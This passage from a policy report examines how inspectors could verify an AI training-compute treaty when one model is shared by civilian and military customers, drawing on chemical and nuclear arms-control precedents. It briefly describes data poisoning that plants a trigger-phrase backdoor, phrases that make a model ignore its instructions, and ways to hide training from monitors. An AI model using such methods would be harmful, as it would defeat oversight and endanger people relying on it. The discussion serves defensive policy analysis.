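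Researchers have run only limited experiments on these methods, according to Baker and colleagues, and someone may yet find a new attack. No frontier training run is publicly known to have gone through such a check.

### Accounting for the chips

Repeating parts of M's training doesn't show what else C's chips were doing. To check for other work, inspectors could measure electricity use, convert it into an estimated number of operations, and subtract the work C declared. A large remainder would suggest an undeclared job.

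C's 100,000 chips draw up to 700 watts each, so M's training takes up to about 393 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. A 10% error in estimating M's training compute is 10^26 operations, equal to the treaty's limit, so total energy alone could not rule out a second run of that size. Baker and colleagues think finer measurements would narrow the error, but that might take a sensor for each of C's 100,000 chips.

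Power use can also reveal training. In large training runs the chips usually work in step, so their power use rises and falls with each round of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a meter outside the chips that picks up this rhythm when someone hides training inside a job declared as inference (running a finished model to answer requests). The meter caught most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise still went undetected about one time in seven after a day, but it needed 93% more computation to train the model equally well. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies a related idea at a much smaller scale, using current measurements from one type of processor, the Nvidia H200 NVL.

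These meters suit shared supply unusually well because they don't read prompts. If C's data centre also answered requests from military users, inspectors could check that the chips were answering requests rather than training a model, without seeing the requests themselves. The readings might still show a surge in demand before a military operation. A government could reduce that risk by releasing the readings weeks later, but this would slow detection.

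Another approach is to record the traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves a cluster, so that its owner can't later deny or alter what passed through. Inspectors would get raw evidence of what the chips did, but they would still have to compare it with the treaty's rules. The method covers only clusters that inspectors already know about.

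### Hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding undeclared sites the hardest of the four tasks. They cite Epoch AI, a research institute that used public sources to locate facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites. It also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them, but the owners of hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, are unknown.

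Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the example treaty's limit of 10^26 operations in 234 days, so a site at the edge of what satellites can find could break the treaty in that time. A military base would be a good place to hide such a site, because guards, fences and heavy power use attract little notice there. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not the legal and sovereignty objections, which would be strongest at such a base.

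### Which secrets affect the base model

Early research on verification mostly left military secrecy for later. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concentrates on unauthorised development and suggests limits on military uses as a topic for future work. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

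For shared models, much depends on which half of the work the secrets concern.

| What inspectors need | What a military customer may want to hide | Effect on checking base model M | Effect on checking the government version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre records | Classified sites and how busy they are | Small, if C trains M in an ordinary data centre | Severe |
| Training logs | Classified data and what the army asked for | Small, unless such data went into pretraining | Severe |
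| Proof that logs match weights | The army's weights | None | Severe |
| Tests of the model | Abilities and weaknesses the two versions share | Serious | Severe |
| Contracts | Prices, purposes and oversight terms | None, unless C claims an exemption for the run | Serious |

Shared chips are a limited problem because the Pentagon's rules put classified cloud services on dedicated hardware, so the army's secret copy should not run on the chips that trained M. But less sensitive military work may share hardware with civilian customers, and C may fine-tune the government version on its main cluster before delivering it. Records of those jobs would be mixed in with the records that inspectors want, and C would have to mark which entries it was withholding.

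Shared staff are harder to separate. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, and many people work on each model. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But if C's best engineers also hold security clearances, some could not lawfully answer questions about part of their work. Inspectors could agree in advance on a narrow list of questions about M's training. If an engineer declined to answer, inspectors would learn little, because the reason could be either a secret contract or a hidden run.

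Classified post-training affects only the government version. *From Pilots to Production* (2026), on AI training across institutions, describes a project with the same split. Reviewers with suitable chips can work with its unclassified portion, but they need access to sites of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US nuclear weapons agency, to reproduce the classified portion. C's inspectors could likewise repeat the steps that led to M but not the army's last step.

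The contracts are largely secret, and even Senator Warren had to ask the Pentagon for them. Inspectors can measure the size of M's training run without the contracts, and would need them only if C's government claimed that M was a military project.

### What tests of the civilian model reveal

Test results are the secret that most affects the base model, M. The treaty's inspectors would want to know what M can do with its refusals and filters removed. Since the army's version is built from M, a rival who saw the results would also learn roughly what that version can do. If the inspectors found that M consistently misreads one kind of radar image, or that a certain phrase makes it ignore its instructions, the army's version would probably have the same flaw.

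Rivals can already learn some of this by questioning M through its public service. An inspection would allow unlimited questions without filters, and perhaps a look inside the weights. C could reveal less by showing inspectors only whether M passed or failed in each category. Even that can be sensitive, because if M fails a test for helping with cyberattacks, a rival learns that the army has a model with that ability.

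Governments also keep their own testing private. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary framework for evaluating AI models but would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. Foreign inspectors could hardly accept an American certificate based on undisclosed tests. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that military AI needs checks by several parties, because current commitments rely on states and companies checking themselves.

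### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already deals with sites that may contain both permitted secrets and violations. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, including a military one. The inspected state must show that it is complying but may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, an arrangement called managed access.

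Under the convention's verification annex, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for banned chemicals. It may also let inspectors choose some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in some other way.

Some chemical inspection methods would transfer well to AI. Inspectors could count chips while the labels on classified racks stayed covered, or pick server halls to inspect at random. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites chemical inspections as a precedent for checking hardware, but warns that such comparisons have significant limits. One limit is that the host of a chemical inspection is allowed to cover or switch off its computers to protect secrets, whereas in an AI inspection the computers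 hold the evidence.

Delays are also a bigger problem for AI inspections than for chemical ones. A host can take up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country to let them inside the perimeter. Traces of a nerve agent may survive that long, but C could delete or move a model within minutes. Managed access would work much better if C had filed its commitments and power readings months before the visit.

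There is little evidence from practice. International inspectors have made thousands of routine visits to chemical plants, but no country requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. States have rehearsed managed access in exercises but have not had to rely on it in a real dispute.

### Information barriers from nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have faced a problem more like that of testing M. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the agency confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from dismantled weapons. An ordinary radiation measurement would have shown this, but it could also have revealed how the weapons were designed.

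Their answer was an information barrier. A detector takes the full measurement inside a shielded enclosure, and a simple computer compares it with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium and the mix of isotopes typical of weapons. Inspectors see only a green or red light for each limit. The host has to trust that the equipment doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspectors have to trust that nobody has tampered with the lights. Engineers built and demonstrated prototypes, but neither country ever put weapon plutonium under the scheme.

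An inspection can test an object for agreed attributes in this way, or compare it with a trusted reference object, known as a template. Both could work for AI in principle. An attribute test could report whether M exceeded an agreed score on questions about biological weapons. A template test could compare the army's weights with M's committed weights and report only whether one descended from the other, so no inspector would hold the army's version.

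A barrier for AI would be much more complicated than a plutonium detector. M's weights alone would fill the memory of 50 H100 chips. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it, so both sides would have to trust hardware they couldn't fully examine. The ministry would also have to put its classified weights into a machine that foreign inspectors had helped to secure.

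Some AI chips already on sale offer a partial substitute through confidential computing, in which each party encrypts its own data and only an agreed program can read both sets. The chip then signs the result to show that this program produced it. Britain's AI Security Institute has used the technique in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined, which shows that a tester and a developer can work this way when both cooperate. Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers to get past the current versions, and note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's related technologies in 2024.

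### Separate facilities

A government could also keep civilian training physically apart from military work. Harack and colleagues advise states not to put AI data centres next to other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can enter without passing anything secret. If C trains M at a purely commercial site and the army fine-tunes its copy elsewhere, most of the obstacles in the table no longer apply to M.

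They also propose a neutral data centre, which the parties would build and guard together so that neither could see the data inside. C would bring its checkpoints there, and the centre would release only the results of the checks. For armies, they suggest studying data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine before the army moved them to secret locations. They list both ideas as topics for further research, so neither is ready to use.

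A treaty can more easily require separate civilian and military buildings than keep a company's civilian and military work separate. C's staff can work at both sites, and a network link or a hard drive can carry M's weights from one to the other. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the nuclear agency's task as making sure that nobody diverts nuclear technology to military purposes. The example treaty, however, allows C to supply the army, so finding M on a military network would not prove a violation. Inspectors would have to determine whether the military site was also training a new model.

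Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A military exemption weakens that presumption, because a ministry with only ordinary secrets to hide would also refuse entry, and the treaty might entitle it to do so. Better technology would not remove this problem.

### An inspection of company C

Suppose C trained M at its own site A, which holds 100,000 H100s. It then fine-tuned the government version there with 10^25 operations, which took less than two and a half days. The army later trained its copy on 10 billion tokens of classified text at site B, a classified data centre with 1,000 H100s. Suppose also that the parties have agreed on all the inspection equipment and that C's government has accepted managed access. These assumptions favour the inspectors, since much of the technology is not ready.

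At site A, the inspectors count the chips, check the serial numbers of a random sample and collect the power readings. They pick 30 training intervals and repeat them in the secure cluster, and all 30 match. C has also committed to the public version of M. The inspectors ask that version in the secure cluster and the public service the same questions and compare the answers. They then test M without its refusals and get a pass or fail result for each dangerous ability.

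C declares the government fine-tuning job but won't disclose its purpose or data. The inspectors can still calculate the most computation it could have used. Even at peak speed, 100,000 H100s could do only about 2 × 10^25 operations while the job ran, a fifth of the treaty's limit.

At site B, the inspectors cannot enter the server hall, but the ministry lets them count the racks through covers and read the building's power meter. With 1,000 H100s, the site would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, or more than six at half speed. The inspectors can therefore rule out a training run covered by the treaty without knowing what the army did there, as long as nobody adds chips or swaps in faster ones.

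| Subject | What the inspectors see | What C or the ministry withholds | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | Chip count, sampled serial numbers, power readings | Names of customers | The site could have trained M in the declared time |
| M's training | Commitments, and a match or mismatch for 30 intervals | Weights, code and data | C very probably didn't fake a tenth or more of the run |
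| Other work at site A | Power patterns | Content of requests | No other large, ordinary training run is likely, though a well-disguised one is possible |
| Public version of M | Its answers in the secure cluster and on the public service | Weights and users' prompts | The public probably gets the version C declared |
| M's dangerous abilities | Pass or fail in each category | Transcripts | Whether M met the agreed standard on those tests |
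| Government fine-tuning | How long it took and how many chips it used | Data, purpose and finished weights | It stayed under the limit, but its effect on the model is unknown |
| Site B | Number of racks and total power | Everything inside the servers | Too small for a covered run in under three years |
| Defense contract | That it exists | Its terms | Nothing about who ordered M or why |
| Undeclared military sites | Nothing | Their existence | Nothing, without intelligence from elsewhere |

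So inspectors can still do most of the check on M even if the army's version is secret. C can prove a good deal about the 10^27-operation training run without disclosing what soldiers ask the model. The inspectors learn almost nothing about how the army's version behaves or what it refuses, which matters for safety duties but not for the training limit. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. For M's pretraining, that looks achievable if the tools mature.

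The result is much worse if site B is large. With 100,000 H100s, the ministry could put another 10^27 operations of reinforcement learning into its copy of M in 234 days. Inspectors could no longer rule out a covered run by counting racks, and the building's total power use might look much the same whether the army was training a model or using one heavily. They could probably tell which it was with a meter that detected the rhythm of training, but only if the ministry let them install one. If it refused, they could confirm every step of M's development at site A and still not know whether the army had doubled M's training compute at site B.

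## Which treaty rules would work for shared models?

Keeping inspectors out of a large site B, as the ministry in the invented example might, matters only if the treaty limits what the army may train there. So a treaty's exemptions determine how much inspectors need to see. This section compares how well five rules would work once governments had adopted them. All five keep the limit of 10^26 operations on civilian training runs but treat the army differently. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar choice about nuclear explosions in the 1970s.

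### The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons (equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT). Article III exempted explosions "for peaceful purposes" and left them to a second agreement. Engineers in both countries had studied using nuclear explosives for large construction projects, such as digging canals. According to the White House fact sheet *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, held by the Ford Library, the American programme had found no technically feasible and economically viable use by 1976, but the Soviet programme was still running.

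The exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions left a gap. The State Department's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes* explains that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a nuclear explosive for war and one for construction. A country could have set off a 500-kiloton device, claimed it was for digging a canal, and kept the weapons data. The White House did not seek ratification of the first treaty until the second was ready. Its main aim in the new talks was to stop peaceful explosions from providing weapons benefits that the first treaty ruled out.

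The talks took six rounds over 18 months. According to the State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, the two sides tried hard to find a way to permit single peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons without helping weapons designers, but found none. The treaty they signed on 28 May 1976 therefore set the same 150-kiloton limit for any single peaceful explosion, and allowing a larger one would require an amendment.

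The negotiators also avoided having to judge each explosion's purpose. Any underground explosion at a declared weapons test site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere came under the new treaty. An agreed statement added that development testing of nuclear explosives was never a peaceful application. Because both categories had the same size limit, neither side could set off a bigger explosion by relabeling it.

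The treaty provided for stricter checks on larger explosions. Below 100 kilotons, each side relied on remote monitoring and on data from the other. Between 100 and 150, observers could come if both sides agreed. Because a construction project might need several explosions at once, the treaty also allowed groups of up to 1,500 kilotons in total, as long as no single explosion exceeded 150. Distant instruments would register only a group's total, so when that total exceeded 150 kilotons, observers could lower instruments into each hole and measure each yield from the speed of the shock wave. Above 500, they could also set up seismometers nearby to detect an undeclared extra explosion. This was the first arms control agreement under which the Soviet Union accepted on-site observation on its territory.

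There is little evidence of how this worked in practice, because the Soviet Union carried out its last peaceful nuclear explosion in 1988 and both treaties entered into force, with stricter protocols, only in December 1990.

The test ban limited weapons and at first exempted civilian work, while the example AI treaty limits civilian training and exempts the military. In both cases, if two activities produce the same thing, exempting one gives countries a way around the limit on the other. Scher and colleagues cite the 150-kiloton cap as a precedent for their limit on training.

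Separate training runs can keep adding training to the same weights, whereas separate nuclear explosions don't add up to a bigger bomb. If the limit applied to each run, company C could stay within it by training model M in ten consecutive runs of 10^26 operations. An AI treaty therefore has to count all the computation used to produce a set of weights. It also needs to give inspectors more access than a nuclear test treaty does, because training runs don't produce seismic waves that can be detected from another continent.

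### Exempt military use, but never training

> No party shall train, or permit anyone to train, a model with more than 10^26 total operations, whoever the customer is. This treaty does not restrict how armed forces use a model.

Under this rule C could not train M, even with a defense contract. It could train a smaller model within the limit, sell it to the public and supply it to the army, which could use it as it liked.

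In the government version, if C spent the full 10^26 operations on the base model, a further 1% of training for the army would exceed the limit. C could leave some room, or the treaty could ignore additions of up to 1%. Ignoring them would hardly weaken the limit, since estimates of training computation can be off by far more.

A limit on training computation that covers both civilian and military models would avoid most of the disputes about design, descent and contracts, because nobody has to classify the training run. It would hold back military and civilian users alike. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year as methods improve. At that rate, a tenfold cut in computation sets developers back about two years, so a model trained within the limit two years from now would roughly match M. The same trend weakens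 any fixed limit over time, so the parties would have to lower it regularly.

*Mind the Gap* argues that computation thresholds and fear of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have distracted policymakers from surveillance and targeting, where AI errors can already kill civilians. This is a good objection to the rule, which would let an army use a small model to draw up its target lists.

Other agreements could solve that problem, though a limit on training isn't meant to. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on AI systems that command human soldiers. These bans would cover how an army uses a model, so they would work equally well whether C, the ministry or a foreign company trained it.

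### Exempt military training until a commercial release

> Training that a party declares as military before it starts is exempt until anyone offers the model, or a model trained from its weights or outputs, to a civilian customer.

C intends to sell M to the public, so M could not keep this exemption, and releasing it would put the country in breach. If C kept M for the ministry, both M and its government version would stay exempt. The army would then have a model built with ten times as much computation as any civilian model could have, at a computing cost of about $1.1 billion.

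This rule is the easiest of the five to check, because a company can hide a training run but can't secretly sell a model to millions of people. A civilian customer is also fairly simple to define, as long as the treaty specifies that a state tax office counts as one.

But the model already exists by the time of the sale, so the rule doesn't protect against what a model of that size could do. C can also learn from the exempt run and use M in-house to build its next commercial model, which the rule doesn't cover. Negotiators in the 1970s looked for a similar arrangement that would allow larger peaceful nuclear explosions without benefits for weapons, and they gave up. An arrangement for AI would be harder, because engineers can use what they remember from a military project in commercial work.

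In the rule's defense, it takes away the main commercial reason for very large runs, except for a developer whose government pays the bill.

### Equal limits, checked by national inspectors

> The limit of 10^26 total operations per model applies to both military and civilian training. Each party shall appoint its own inspectors to check its military sites and certify the results.

C still couldn't train M, and the army's training of its own copy would count towards the same limit as C's. But the ministry's own inspectors would now check site B, and other countries would receive a certificate.

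Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose something similar for testing AI weapons. Countries would agree on common standards, and each government would test its weapons with its own personnel, without disclosing sensitive details. This suits weapons testing because an army wants to know whether its weapons work. But a ministry that has secretly broken a training limit has no interest in an honest result, and the inspectors would work for the same government. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* opposes self-verification but favours limits on military computation. It hypothesises that computation is a better guide to specific risks in military AI than in general AI, but this is still untested.

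Foreign checks that grow with the size of the site, like those in the 1976 treaty, would make the certificates more credible. The time a site needs to reach 10^26 operations gives a natural scale:

| Military site | Time to reach 10^26 operations at half of peak speed | Possible foreign check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100 chips | More than six years | National certificate and a yearly count of covered racks |
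| 10,000 H100 chips | 234 days | A power meter that can detect training |
| 100,000 H100 chips | 23 days | Observers on site throughout |

National inspectors would check the content of the work at every site, and foreign inspectors would check only its scale. A ministry could keep foreign inspectors out by keeping its sites small. The system would fail if the ministry had a large secret site, but so would any other rule that limits military training.

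Governments would probably ask for a wartime exception. The 1976 protocol had an emergency clause that cut the notice period to 30 days but lowered the limit to 100 kilotons. An AI treaty could likewise let an army start training a model without the usual notice while keeping the limit in place.

### Separate models, data centers and staff

> Armed forces shall use only models that dedicated staff have trained from scratch in dedicated data centers. The limit does not apply to that training.

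The government version of M would be illegal because it descends from a commercial model. C could sell the public a smaller model within the limit. The ministry would have to pay for its own pretraining, which could be of any size. A staff officer who used C's public chatbot to plan an exercise would break the treaty.

The case for separation comes mostly from writers concerned with security rather than training limits. *Mind the Gap* starts from traceability, the requirement that engineers can document every part of a military system from its source. Commercial models can't meet it, because their developers train them on huge numbers of web pages and hire many people to label data and score answers. An adversary could plant text on the web for a developer to collect, or work as a labeller and reward bad answers. The model might then behave normally until a certain phrase triggers the planted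 behaviour. *Mind the Gap* adds that attackers can often get around safeguards added by fine-tuning, so adapting a commercial model afterwards doesn't solve the problem.

Khlaaf and Myers West treat the lack of separation between civilian and military models as a supply-chain weakness that could let outsiders access or change a military model's data and parameters. They also argue that a general-purpose model can fail in more ways than one built for a single military job. The Navy's chief information officer warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. The Navy has since told its commands to move to GenAI.mil, which runs commercial products.

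Simmons-Edler and colleagues want to separate military from civilian work to protect civilian research. They fear that defense money will determine what researchers can publish, whom they can hire and which foreign colleagues they can work with. They ask universities and companies to disclose military funding and to commit to separating personnel, models, infrastructure and funding. They propose voluntary declarations because they think no single policy suits every institution.

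Their paper also describes a legal danger. Under Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a data center or a model that serves both an army and the public. If C's site A answered requests from hospitals and from a targeting unit, an enemy might claim the right to bomb it. That claim would be harder to make if C served the military from a separate site.

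A second training run the size of M would add about $1.1 billion in computing costs. The Pentagon could afford that, but a country that spends $20 billion a year on defense would need more than 5% of its budget. Each new generation of models would add the same cost again. The Pentagon's target of getting new models within 30 days of public release would also become meaningless, because its models would no longer be released publicly.

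Skilled staff may be scarcer than money. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, so if the total is in the thousands, a second team for every leading model would take a noticeable share of it.

An army could reduce the cost by building narrow models, which *Mind the Gap* says can be more effective at their particular tasks. This argument is convincing for jobs such as recognising vehicles in satellite images, but much less so for planning, programming and summarising reports, where users want the broad knowledge that comes from very large pretraining runs.

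The security benefit is also smaller than it looks, because a separate model pretrained on the same web pages would be trained on the same planted text. Avoiding that text would require carefully selected data, and a general model trained on much less data would probably be weaker. *Mind the Gap* concedes that military-only models would still make mistakes and that attackers could still extract training data by studying their answers. It recommends assessing whether such models are feasible and more accurate, but does not claim that they are.

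A treaty rule requiring full separation would also leave the largest military runs without any limit. Inspectors would find civilian sites easier to check, but they would have trouble proving that the army wasn't using a copy of M, because that would require comparing M with the army's secret weights.

### No military exemption

> Every provision of this treaty applies to armed forces and intelligence agencies as it does to companies, and international inspectors may enter their AI sites.

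Company C couldn't train model M for any customer, civilian or military. If it supplied the army with a smaller model, the duties on testing, safeguards and incident reports would also cover the government version, and the reports would have to include mistaken air strikes.

The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest to this rule in its article on training, but with far lower limits. It would cap new models at 10^24 operations, a thousandth of M's 10^27, and post-training at 10^23, a hundredth of the 10^25 used for the government version. It would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility, so even a small classified server room would need monitoring.

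This rule is the hardest to avoid, because a military label brings no advantage. But it also requires a ministry to expose the most. Under the draft, the international technical body can request checkpoints of a model it monitors, including the finished model. If an army's model were trained on classified text, this would mean handing its weights to a body whose decisions a rival country can veto. Anyone who obtained the weights could study the model's weaknesses and might extract secrets from it.

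The draft's protections include a log of who saw what and a ban on inspectors taking storage devices or data out of the building. These protect the training data better than the weights. An information barrier like those designed for nuclear inspections would work better, if engineers could build one that both sides trusted.

### The five rules compared

| Rule | Clarity of classification | Room for avoidance | Verification | Cost to civilian customers | Cost to defense customers |
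|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt military use, never training | High, since the customer doesn't matter | Small, mainly hidden sites | Good at civilian sites, dependent on access at large military ones | About two years' delay in getting a model like M | The same delay |
| Exempt military training until release | High after a sale, low before it | Large, through in-house use and shared engineers | Sales are easy to see, internal use is not | The same delay | No delay, but about $1.1 billion for M |
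| Equal limits, national inspectors | High | Moderate, through false certificates | Weak without foreign checks | The same delay | The same delay |
| Separate models, data centers and staff | High for buildings, low for staff | Moderate, through copied weights and staff who change jobs | Good at civilian sites, poor for military copies | The same delay | About $1.1 billion for each model like M, and slower updates |
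| No military exemption | High | Smallest | Strongest on paper, but the most intrusive | The same delay | The same delay, plus exposure of secrets and duties on use |

Civilian customers face the same delay in every row because every rule keeps the civilian limit. The main choice is whether that limit also applies to the army. Exempting military training produces either the most avoidance or the highest cost, and it permits the training runs that the treaty is supposed to prevent. On these criteria, the best of the five rules exempts military use but never training, because a shared model then doesn't have to be labeled civilian or military.

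That rule would work better with parts of two others. One part would scale checks by site size, so that foreign inspectors would enter only the large military sites. The other would require separate buildings, but not separate models or staff. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates keeping AI data centers apart from sensitive military facilities as highly feasible within one or two years. It also recommends keeping other computing out of AI data centers, because power readings are of little use if unrelated machines share the building.

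C would then train its smaller model at site A, where inspectors could repeat parts of the run. The army would adapt its copy at site B on 1,000 chips in covered racks and use it for whatever the laws of war allow. If the ministry later wanted 100,000 chips at site B, even just to answer soldiers' requests, it would have to accept foreign observers there or spread the chips over many smaller sites. If those sites could train one model together over fast links, spreading the chips would defeat the checks, so the treaty would have to count linked sites as one.
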